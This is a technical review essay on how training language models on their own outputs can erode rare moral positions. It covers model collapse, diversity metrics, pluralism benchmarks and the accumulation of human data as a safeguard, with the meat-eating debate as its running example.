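# Human data, data accumulation and diversity objectives as safeguards for moral diversity in self-trained language models

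## How training on model outputs can narrow moral views

A large language model is a computer program that writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it calculates. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of text, most of it written by humans. They then adjust it using example answers and judgements about which answers are better, and language models now produce much of this later material. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stage, that model-written example answers have "largely won" over human ones. Lambert puts the price of a human judgement at about a dollar or more, and that of a model's judgement at less than a cent.

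Self-training means training a model on text that it, an earlier version of it or a similar model wrote, often over several rounds. The practice is cheap, and Lambert holds that the leading models need model-written data to reach their best performance. But if a model seldom expresses a position, its successor's training data will contain few examples of that position. The view that eating meat is wrong might appear in one answer in twenty from the first model, one in forty from the second and none from the fifth, even though no developer decided to remove it.

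### One round of self-training

A common form of the loop is rejection sampling. In Lambert's account, the developer picks a set of prompts, often the same ones used in an earlier training stage. The current model writes candidate answers to each prompt, typically 10 to 30 or more, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. A scoring model grades every candidate. The developer then trains the model on the answers with the highest grades and discards the rest. If there is another round, the newly trained model writes the candidates.

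The rule for choosing which model outputs to train on affects which views remain in the data. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four candidate answers to each. One rule keeps the best answer to each prompt. Another keeps the five best answers overall, which include two for the third prompt and none for the fifth. If the fifth prompt were a moral question, the second rule would drop it from that round of training, while the first would keep one answer and so most likely one position.

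Some training loops have no grading step. A developer can train on whatever the model wrote, or unknowingly collect model-written text from the web. Even then, the Oxford researcher Yarin Gal told Communications of the ACM, some filtering has usually happened, because people do not post everything a chatbot writes for them.

### The training methods

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to that answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate a target answer $y^*$ by making this quantity small:

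$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y^* \mid x)$$

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that when each prompt has one target answer, a model that can fit the data perfectly gives that answer probability one. If the training set instead has a hundred answers to the same question, and five of them call eating meat wrong, the loss is lowest when the model expresses that view five per cent of the time. SFT therefore teaches the model the proportions of views in its training data, even when they arose by chance in a small sample.

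A reward model is a scoring model that developers fit to comparisons between answers. The usual version gives each answer a score $r$ and ties the scores to the chance that a judge prefers the first of two answers:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55 of 100 judges prefer an answer defending meat-eating to one condemning it. The formula then gives the first answer a score about 0.2 higher. This gap reflects the narrow majority, but any later step that picks the higher-scoring answer ignores the 45 judges who preferred the other one.

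Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such scores to change the model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the standard recipe at OpenAI: SFT on human demonstrations, then training a reward model, then optimising the language model against it. They noted that the last two steps can repeat, with people comparing outputs of the newest model, so RLHF can be a self-training loop. About 40 contractors supplied the labels, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result matched the preferences of a specific group, mostly these labellers and the researchers, rather than "human values" more broadly.

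Optimising a score without restraint can pull a model far from sensible text, so developers add a KL penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early example. The model $\pi$ then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

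where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, usually the one from before this stage, and a larger $\beta$ means a stronger tie to it. A small calculation gives a feel for the quantity. If the reference model calls eating meat wrong in 5% of its answers and the new model never does, with everything else in proportion, the KL is $\log(1/0.95)$, or about 0.05. Erasing a position that made up half the answers gives about 0.69. The penalty for losing a rare view is small because the view was rare.

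Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It takes pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ and minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

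If the chosen answer in a preference pair defends meat-eating and the rejected answer condemns it, training on that pair makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. Lambert adds that in practice the probability of both answers often falls, but the rejected answer's probability falls more.

### Drift and selection

A rare position can become rarer in this loop for two different reasons. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) separates them in a mathematical model of text that people and programs repeatedly publish and learn from.

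Drift is chance. Take a model that calls eating meat wrong in 5% of its answers, and let the developer train the next model on 100 of those answers with no filter at all. On average five of the hundred will express the view, so its expected share does not change. The actual number varies, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, and the next model inherits whatever number came up. In Riis's formula the chance that a form with share $p$ is missing entirely from a batch of $M$ samples is

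$$(1-p)^M$$

Riis states this for words. Applied to whole answers, it means the 5% position has a 0.6% chance of being missing from a batch of 100 and a 36% chance of being missing from a batch of 20. A 1% position has a 37% chance of being missing from a batch of 100. If each round's outputs replace all earlier data, the missing view does not come back. "Once you don't sample, then they disappear," Gal told Communications of the ACM. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that, for simple word distributions, the time until a word vanishes grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text.

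These results hold strictly for simple models that give zero probability to anything absent from their data. A real language model usually starts each round already trained on a great deal of text about vegetarianism, so one batch without the view will not reduce its probability to zero. Riis therefore presents the mathematics as an idealised case rather than a description of how modern models behave.

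Selection changes the mix of views systematically. If a judge in the same round passes only a quarter of the answers that call eating meat wrong but half of the others, that view's share falls from 5% of all answers to about 2.6% of those that pass (again with invented numbers). A second round with the same judge would roughly halve it again. Sampling a million answers instead of a hundred would make drift negligible but would not change this decline.

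A model judge could disfavor a moral position on meat without having any rule about it. Lambert lists a bias toward length and a preference for their own outputs among the known faults of model judges, and either could work against a position whose defenders write shorter or less familiar prose. In Riis's model, however, publication that rewards quality, correctness or novelty can sustain richer structure in the text, while publication that merely mirrors existing statistics makes it shallower. Whether that structure would include rare moral positions depends on what the filter rewards.

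### Model collapse

The best-known result about such loops comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024; first version 2023). They defined model collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set. In early collapse, the model loses rare content, the "tails" of the distribution. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that hardly resembles the original, often with much less variety. For the simplest case, with a fixed list of possible outputs and only sampling error, they showed that the process must end with a single output, and that each output's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. A position with a 5% share would therefore have a 5% chance of becoming the only output and would otherwise disappear.

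Their language experiment measured perplexity, the standard score for how well a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. (A model that gave every actual next token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20.) The model then generated a synthetic dataset of the same size, the next model trained on that, and so on. When later rounds used no original text, the researchers reported a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the degradation was minor. In one example of a degraded model's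 output, the ninth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The models in the experiment generated text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuations instead of drawing at random. This favoured common text from the start, so the experiment did not show the effect of drift alone.

Other researchers dispute the result's importance. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, including growing test error, shrinking variance and the disappearance of rare data. Two groups looked at the same image model, whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues think the catastrophic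 versions of collapse unrealistically assume that developers delete all earlier data after each round, but they consider the threat to rare content real. The loss of rare content is the kind of collapse that matters most for moral views, and it can happen while a model's average error looks good.

### Countermeasures and what they might preserve

The simplest remedy is to keep the human-written text. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes this as retaining some of the original data and adding generated text to it. This slows the degradation, according to the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo in *Communications of the ACM*. But the human share can still shrink. If every round adds as much model-written text as there was human text at the start, human text makes up half the data after one round and a tenth after nine. A developer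 can instead fix the human share, as Shumailov and colleagues did at 10% of the original data.

The remaining option is to change the objective, so that training rewards variety or aims at a chosen distribution of answers. This addresses a problem that human data may not, since a reward that gives low scores to a position will keep doing so however much human text the model is trained on. The approaches can also be combined. Ouyang and colleagues added updates on the original pretraining text to their RLHF runs, though they did this to recover lost scores on language benchmarks.

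It is not obvious which of three things such a safeguard should protect. The first is a position's default share, which is how often it appears when the prompt asks for no particular view. A weaker aim is that the position should still appear somewhere in the outputs. Whether it does depends on the sample size, since a view found in one answer per thousand has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a hundred. The third is steerability, the model's ability to express the position faithfully on request. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products by default but switches once it learns that the user is vegan. Because the assistant switches, its narrow default does that user little harm.

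Their experiments suggest that such an arrangement is not safe to assume. They fine-tuned three models toward one side of everyday value disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at arguing or choosing the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view. Further training on that recognition task alone restored much of the steerability and left the default mostly unchanged, so steerability and the default can change separately. The training labels were deliberately one-sided and did not come from repeated self-training, so the size of the effect in ordinary self-training remains unknown.

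Whether it is bad for a model's moral answers to narrow is a separate ethical question. Someone who thinks a rare position is mistaken may be glad to see it disappear from the model's answers.

Researchers have tested most safeguards on perplexity, test error or the variety of outputs, none of which measures the range of moral views. Suppose that 1% of a test text defends a rare position, and that a model's perplexity doubles from 20 to 40 on that 1% but stays at 20 on the rest. Its overall perplexity rises only to about 20.14, a change that few experimenters would notice. Varied wording can also mislead, because a hundred differently phrased answers may all conclude that eating meat is fine. Diyi Yang, a Stanford researcher in language processing, told Communications of the ACM that there had been very little work on how model collapse affects diversity, partly because companies do not publish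 how they train their large models. It remains unclear whether a safeguard that succeeds on perplexity or variety also preserves the range of moral positions that a model expresses, or can express when asked.

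## Measuring the range of views separately from wording and meaning

Whether a safeguard keeps rare moral positions in a model's answers depends partly on what the researcher counts. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) found about 80 measures of diversity under more than 100 names, and most papers did not justify their choice of measure. The survey borrows the terms variety, balance and disparity from other sciences. Applied to moral views, variety is the number of positions a model expresses, balance is how evenly its answers divide among them, and disparity is how far apart the positions are. Most measures in use are instead based on words or general similarity of meaning, and they can rise while the number of positions falls.

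### Two sets of answers

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose one model gives these four answers to the question "Is it wrong to eat meat?":

- Eating meat is morally fine.
- People may enjoy a steak without guilt.
- Nothing about a chicken dinner is unethical.
- Humans have always hunted, and rightly so.

Another model gives these:

- Eating meat is morally fine.
- Eating meat is morally wrong.
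- Eating meat is not morally wrong.
- Eating meat is not morally fine.

The first set is one-sided and the second is evenly divided. The simplest measures of variety are based only on wording. One of these, the distinct n-gram score, is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set divided by the total number of n-grams. For single words, the one-sided set scores 24/26, or 0.92, and the divided set scores 7/22, or 0.32, so the model with only one view appears almost three times as diverse.

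Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested this weakness by asking crowdworkers to write sets of replies with either varied or uniform content, and to vary the wording in both. Counting distinct n-grams barely distinguished the two kinds of set. Scores from neural models of sentence similarity did better, and human raters did much better than any automatic measure. Raising the sampling temperature, a common way to get more varied text, mostly changed the form of the answers rather than their content. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) adds that the accuracy of wording-based measures can drop below 40% on low-quality text, which is a problem when studying models whose text is getting worse.

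Embedding distance aims at meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers $e_i$, and the cosine between two lists is close to 1 when the model treats the texts as similar. For $K$ answers, the score is one minus the average cosine over all pairs:

$$D_{\text{emb}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The Vendi score uses the same cosines to estimate how many different answers the set effectively contains. It arranges them in a $K \times K$ table, divides by $K$, takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and computes

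$$\exp\!\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi score is 1 if all the answers are identical and $K$ if every cosine between different answers is zero. If every pair in the one-sided set has a cosine of 0.5 and every pair in the divided set has a cosine of 0.9, the one-sided set has the higher distance (0.5 against 0.1) and the higher Vendi score (2.9 against 1.4).

Those cosines are made up, but standard embedding models do tend to overlook stance. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) instructed three models to find arguments on one side of a claim. On one test set, 39.7% of the arguments that the best model retrieved were on the right topic but the wrong side. Further training cut this to 2%, which shows that embeddings can represent stance, but it also led to more arguments on the wrong topic.

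A contradiction score comes closer to measuring positions. It uses an inference classifier, a model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, $s_{ij}$ is the probability that one follows from the other minus the probability that they contradict each other, averaged over both directions. The score is one minus the average $s_{ij}$. It is 0 if all the answers imply one another, 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh agreements. With a perfect classifier, the divided set would score 1.33 and the one-sided set about 1, since hunting and guilt-free steak are separate points.

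This ranks the two sets correctly, but the score is hard to interpret for larger sets. Sixteen unrelated remarks score 1.00, and sixteen answers split evenly between two contradictory positions score almost the same, 1.07. A rare view also raises the score only slightly. If 19 of 20 answers imply one another and the last contradicts them all, the score is only 0.2.

### Measures that count positions

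To count positions directly, someone has to label each answer by the position it takes. The labels give the stance distribution, which is 100% to 0% in the one-sided set and 50% to 50% in the divided one. A researcher can then compare this distribution with one of two targets.

One target is a list of positions that ought to appear. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a response "Overton-pluralistic" if it contains all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that public debate treats as acceptable. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, split this into two numbers. If $O_H$ is the set of positions with human support and $O_M$ the set that the model expresses, then

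$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

Validity is needed because without it a model could raise its coverage by listing every imaginable view, including views nobody holds. Someone must also decide which answers are reasonable, and the *Roadmap* warns that a badly chosen range could produce false balance.

The other target is how often people give each answer. Total variation distance, a common choice, is half the sum of the differences between the model's share $P(y)$ and the human share $Q(y)$:

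$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

The table applies all these measures to the example, supposing that 95% of people think eating meat is fine and 5% think it is wrong.

| Measure | One-sided set | Divided set |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Embedding distance (assumed cosines) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Vendi score (same cosines) | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Contradiction score (perfect classifier) | about 1 | 1.33 |
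| Share saying fine / wrong | 100% / 0% | 50% / 50% |
| Coverage of the two positions | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total variation from human shares | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Even the measures that count positions give conflicting results. The divided set covers both views, but the one-sided set is much closer to the human shares. Total variation can be lower for a model that drops a rare view than for one that overstates it. A model that never calls eating meat wrong is 0.05 from the human distribution, while one that says so 15% of the time is 0.10 away. In a similar example from Wu and Bodhwani, people divide 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers and a model divides 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, although the model has dropped an answer that one person in ten chose. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting missing answers separately.

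Population averages can also hide errors about individual groups. In a second example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups choose an answer 80% and 20% of the time, but a model imitating each group chooses it 20% and 80% of the time. The model's overall share is 50%, which matches the population, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

### Olmo 3: more varied words, less varied meaning

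Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, applied four measures to the same models: embedding distance, the Vendi score, a contradiction score and a length-corrected version of distinct n-grams. They studied 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers release the model after each training stage. All the checkpoints have about 7 billion parameters and were trained from the same base model, which had learned only to continue text.

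Three of the checkpoints belong to the Think line, which went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. The three Instruct checkpoints went through the same sequence of methods, but started from the Think model after SFT and trained on about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including several GPT models. Six RL-Zero checkpoints went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The Think line shows what training once on a large amount of model-written data can do, though none of these checkpoints went through many rounds of self-training.

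The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and two collections of value-laden prompts. Every model wrote 16 answers to each prompt at the same temperature, and the researchers compared only the final answers, not the reasoning before them. Averaged over all tasks, SFT removed 62% of the base model's embedding distance in the Think line. DPO removed another 4% and reinforcement learning restored 4%, leaving 38%. In the Instruct line, SFT removed 38%, DPO 23% and reinforcement learning 5%, leaving 34%. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the distance but answered at most 61% of questions correctly on a test of school mathematics, compared with 93% for Think.

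Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different timing of the losses in variety largely to the data, because both lines used the same methods in the same order. The Think line learned from only two teachers and lost the most variety at SFT. However, the Instruct line started from a model that had already lost variety, which confounds the comparison. Suppressing the Think models' written reasoning did not restore the variety.

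The results for PRISM, a collection of prompts on contested topics from people in many countries, show how far the measures diverge:

| Model | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Wording variety | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.408 | 4.6 | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| Think, final | 0.091 | 1.6 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Instruct, final | 0.090 | 1.6 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Embedding distance fell by 78% for both the Think and Instruct models, while wording variety roughly tripled. The Vendi score uses the same embeddings, so it is not independent confirmation of the fall. On most other tasks, wording variety held steady or rose while variety of meaning fell. A researcher measuring only wording would have concluded that training made the answers to these prompts more diverse.

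It is unclear how the positions themselves changed. The Think model's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing several stances or was incoherent. They interpret the Instruct model's lower score as a narrowing of stance as well as form. That seems too strong, since a score of 0.95 could also come from answers that mostly make unrelated points. The classifier was also built for single sentences, so they had to match long answers sentence by sentence, which adds noise. They acknowledge that their measures cannot identify which perspectives a model has lost.

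Part of the fall may also have a more benign explanation. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that the apparent loss of diversity after such training is largely due to the removal of poor answers and to longer answers that combine what the base model spread over several. If all 16 answers to the question about meat set out both sides, the embedding distance between them would be close to zero even though neither side was missing. Someone would have to label the positions in the PRISM answers to find out how often this happened.

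### Richer-looking text after eleven generations

*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (Liu, 2026) found a similar split within language itself. Liu ran five small models, with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, through eleven generations of self-training. In each generation, a model wrote 3,000 texts and then trained on them, with no human text mixed in. Liu tracked 17 features of the writing, chosen in advance and ranked by how many nested grammatical relations they need.

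In GPT-2, the smallest model, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" rose by 126% and hedges such as "perhaps" by 44%, while question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. The usual signs of rich language still increased, with the share of different words in a 100-word window rising from 89% to 98% and sentence trees becoming 45% deeper. The model's perplexity on its own text fell from 41 to 13, which only means that it predicted that text better.

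Across all five models, grammatical depth correlated with the rate of decline at 0.54, while a feature's original frequency correlated with it at only 0.23. Fine-tuning on human text showed no such pattern. The result is only a tendency, since in GPT-2 alone the correlation was not statistically significant, and in one of the larger models question marks became more common. It still suggests that rarity is not the only thing that makes a feature vulnerable. The sampling settings may explain part of the pattern, because they cut off unlikely words in every generation.

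None of the 17 features is a moral position, but the ones that grew can make a text sound balanced. Liu quotes a tenth-generation text on climate change that opens with "However, some argue that". A careless reader or automatic judge could mistake such phrases for a real survey of opinion.

### Moral dilemmas on which people disagree

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison with human judgements. The researchers collected everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, had a language model rewrite them so that other models would not recognise the source, and kept 1,618. They also had 51,776 human judgements of these dilemmas, an average of 32 each. Every judgement included a verdict (acceptable or unacceptable) and a reason. The researchers then asked language models for the same number of judgements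 on each dilemma and compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts.

Models matched people well where at least 90% of people agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 0.34 on average. Pooling answers from several models reduced the difference only to about 0.30. The models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

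Some of this gap is due to chance. If people are evenly split and a model has the same probabilities, two samples of 32 verdicts will still differ by about 0.10 on average. When 95% of people agree, the samples will differ by about 0.04. Sampling error therefore explains part of the rise in the gap, but most of the rise must come from the models.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the reasons into 60 groups, such as autonomy, care and honesty. The ten most common groups made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Normalised entropy, which is higher when mentions are spread more evenly, was 0.46 for the models and 0.57 for people. Two sets of answers can therefore have the same distribution of stances but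 differ in the range of moral reasons given for them.

The narrowness was at least partly due to the models' defaults. When Russo and colleagues gave the models sets of values that people tend to cite on a topic, agreement with human judgements improved by 64%. The human judgements came from Reddit users, who are not representative of the public, and a two-way verdict could not record the view that both sides behaved badly.

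### How many viewpoints one answer covers

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage by asking people whether they felt represented. The researchers recruited a sample of 1,208 people that matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each participant three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements and rated answers from eight language models on a scale from 1 ("not at all represented") to 5 ("fully represented"). The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4.

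The eight models each covered between 35% and 41% of viewpoints on average, and together they covered only 69%. A weighted version of the score gives more credit for representing larger groups. On gun control, for instance, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that represents only the largest (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) scores 0.33 without weights and about 0.66 with them. The unweighted score is better for tracking rare positions, because the weighted one barely changes when a small group drops out.

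Neutrality is also different from range of views, since a bland, centrist answer may avoid offending anyone but still represent few people. Among the seven models that people had also rated for political slant, those rated more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (correlation −0.41), though seven models are too few to establish a pattern.

The benchmark provides little information about very rare views. Each of 1,208 people answered three of the 60 questions, so each question had about 60 respondents. The 5% group on gun control was therefore about three people, and there is a 55% chance that a group of 60 includes nobody who holds a view with 1% support.

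*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) split real online discussions into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, so a test in which users reveal no beliefs can overstate how many views a user will see in practice.

### Judges, options and question wording

Labelling thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how well participants would feel represented. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging a participant's other ratings.

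They also report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated benchmark scores, which makes the judge look better than it is. In each test they replaced the human ratings of one model and kept those of the other seven, so most of the ranking could hardly change. The rank correlation between the paper's eight predicted scores and the eight human scores is only about 0.26. The judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people ranked it seventh.

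Judges also make mistakes about stance itself. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from arguments, found that leading models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints and misread arguments that concede a point, such as "Meat is nutritious, but killing animals for it is wrong."

When a position is rare, even a judge with a small error rate can produce more false labels than correct ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 answers call eating meat wrong, and that a judge correctly labels nine of them but also gives that label to 2% of the rest. It will report about 29 such answers, of which about 20 are false. If the position then disappears, the judge will still report about 20, so the measured share will fall only from 2.9% to 2% and the position will seem to have become less common. People should therefore check the answers that a judge assigns to rare positions, along with a sample of the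 others.

Multiple-choice questions do not need a judge, but the results cannot include a position that is not among the options. If the only options are "wrong" and "not wrong", the results cannot show the view that factory farming is wrong but hunting is acceptable. Wording also matters, since someone could consistently answer no to "Is it wrong to eat meat?" and yes to the similar-sounding "Should people eat less meat?" Wu and Bodhwani also warn that the probabilities a model gives to the options, the answers it writes and the percentages it reports for itself are different quantities. They advise researchers to state the order of the options, the prompt format, the temperature and the number of samples. A fair comparison of a model before and after self-training keeps all of these the same.

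### How many answers a rare position requires

By Riis's formula, a position with share $p$ is missing from $n$ answers with probability $(1-p)^n$. A researcher therefore needs about 300 answers ($\log 0.05 / \log 0.99$) to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% position at least once, and about 3,000 for a 0.1% position. The studies above used far fewer per question because they were not looking for individual rare positions. With the 16 answers that Karouzos and colleagues drew, a 1% position has a 15% chance of appearing and a 5% position has a 56% chance. With the 32 that Russo and colleagues drew, a 1% position has a 28% chance. Averaging over hundreds of prompts can still reveal a general narrowing, but not which view has disappeared on which question.

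Researchers need many more answers to detect that a position has become rarer than to detect that it is present. If a position falls from 1% to 0.5% of answers to a question between two generations of a model, a researcher needs about 4,700 answers to that question from each generation to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level.

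## Keeping the original human data while model outputs accumulate

A view that disappears by chance can return only if some of the text that expressed it is still in the training data. The simplest safeguard is therefore to delete nothing. Researchers usually compare two ways of building the training data for each new model:

- Under *replace*, the first model learns from human text and then writes a dataset of the same size. The second model learns from that dataset alone and writes another for the third. No model after the first sees the human text.
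- Under *accumulate*, the developer adds each model's output to everything collected so far. The third model learns from human text, the first model's output and the second model's output in equal parts. The human share shrinks every round, but the human texts stay.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that developers do not delete earlier data, but they make this argument only about pretraining, the first and largest training stage. A rejection-sampling loop that trains only on the newest model's answers is closer to replacing data than to accumulating it.

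### Experiments on children's stories

The main evidence for accumulation comes from *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024). They pretrained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with about 470 million tokens. In each round, they trained a new model from scratch, usually for one pass through the data, and then used it to generate a dataset as large as the original. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so even the "real" data came from models. The experiment therefore tests whether the training loop stays close to its starting text, regardless of whether people or models produced that text.

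The researchers measured cross-entropy loss on stories held back from training. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. The sampling temperature was 1.0 unless the table gives another value.

| Model | First model | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace | Fourth, larger synthetic set | Tenth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – | 9.85 |
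| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – | – |

Replacing the data raised the loss for every model. For GPT-2 at the normal temperature, perplexity tripled from about 6 to 18 by the tenth model. Accumulating data lowered the loss slightly in every case.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone could explain its advantage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which each dataset was as large as the accumulated one but came entirely from the latest model. GPT-2's loss still rose, to 2.18. More data helped but did not make up for losing the original stories.

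The accumulate results in the table are for the fourth model, when a quarter of the training data was still original, so they do not show what happens once original text is scarce. The small improvement over the first model probably came from longer training, since the fourth model was trained on four times as much text.

The researchers found a similar contrast in a model that generates the shapes of drug-like molecules. Its test loss rose when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed roughly constant over eight rounds when the data accumulated. They also mention another group's earlier image experiment in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation, though seemingly only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as had accumulated so far.

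### Why the error stays bounded

Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, shows why keeping old data helps. Let $w_n$ be the coefficients that the $n$th model learns. This model labels a new batch of data, adding random noise as it does so. If the next model learned from that batch alone, the noise would shift its coefficients by some random error $e_{n+1}$. Under replace, the whole error carries over:

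$$w_{n+1} = w_n + e_{n+1}$$

Under accumulate, the new batch is only one of $n+1$. The earlier $n$ batches together still give $w_n$, so the next model learns an average:

$$w_{n+1} = \frac{n\,w_n + (w_n + e_{n+1})}{n+1} = w_n + \frac{e_{n+1}}{n+1}$$

The batch in round $i$ thus shifts the coefficients by only $1/i$ of its own error. Test error is a squared distance, so that batch contributes $1/i^2$. With $d$ input variables, $T$ data points per round and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected test error of the $n$th model is

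$$\text{replace: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2}$$

The sum $1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.645, so the error stays below 1.645 times that of the first model, however many rounds follow. If each round's data replaces the earlier data instead, the error grows without limit.

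The control with larger synthetic datasets falls in between. Its sum is $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots$, which grows slowly but without limit. After 100 rounds, the error would be 100 times the first model's under replace, 5.2 times with the larger synthetic datasets and 1.63 times under accumulate. A developer who discards old data can still bound the error by using a larger dataset each round, but *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that dataset size must grow faster than in proportion to the number of rounds. If the datasets double in size every round, the error in estimating an average levels off at twice its original value.

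In this regression the models only label data, and the inputs stay the same in every round. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, found the same constant in a much wider class of statistical models, including the softmax calculation that a language model uses to turn internal scores into token probabilities. By their measure, a model at any stage of accumulation is as accurate as one trained on at least 60% of the original human data alone. The result assumes very large batches and a model that can represent the true distribution. It also treats the softmax's input features as given, whereas a real language model learns them.

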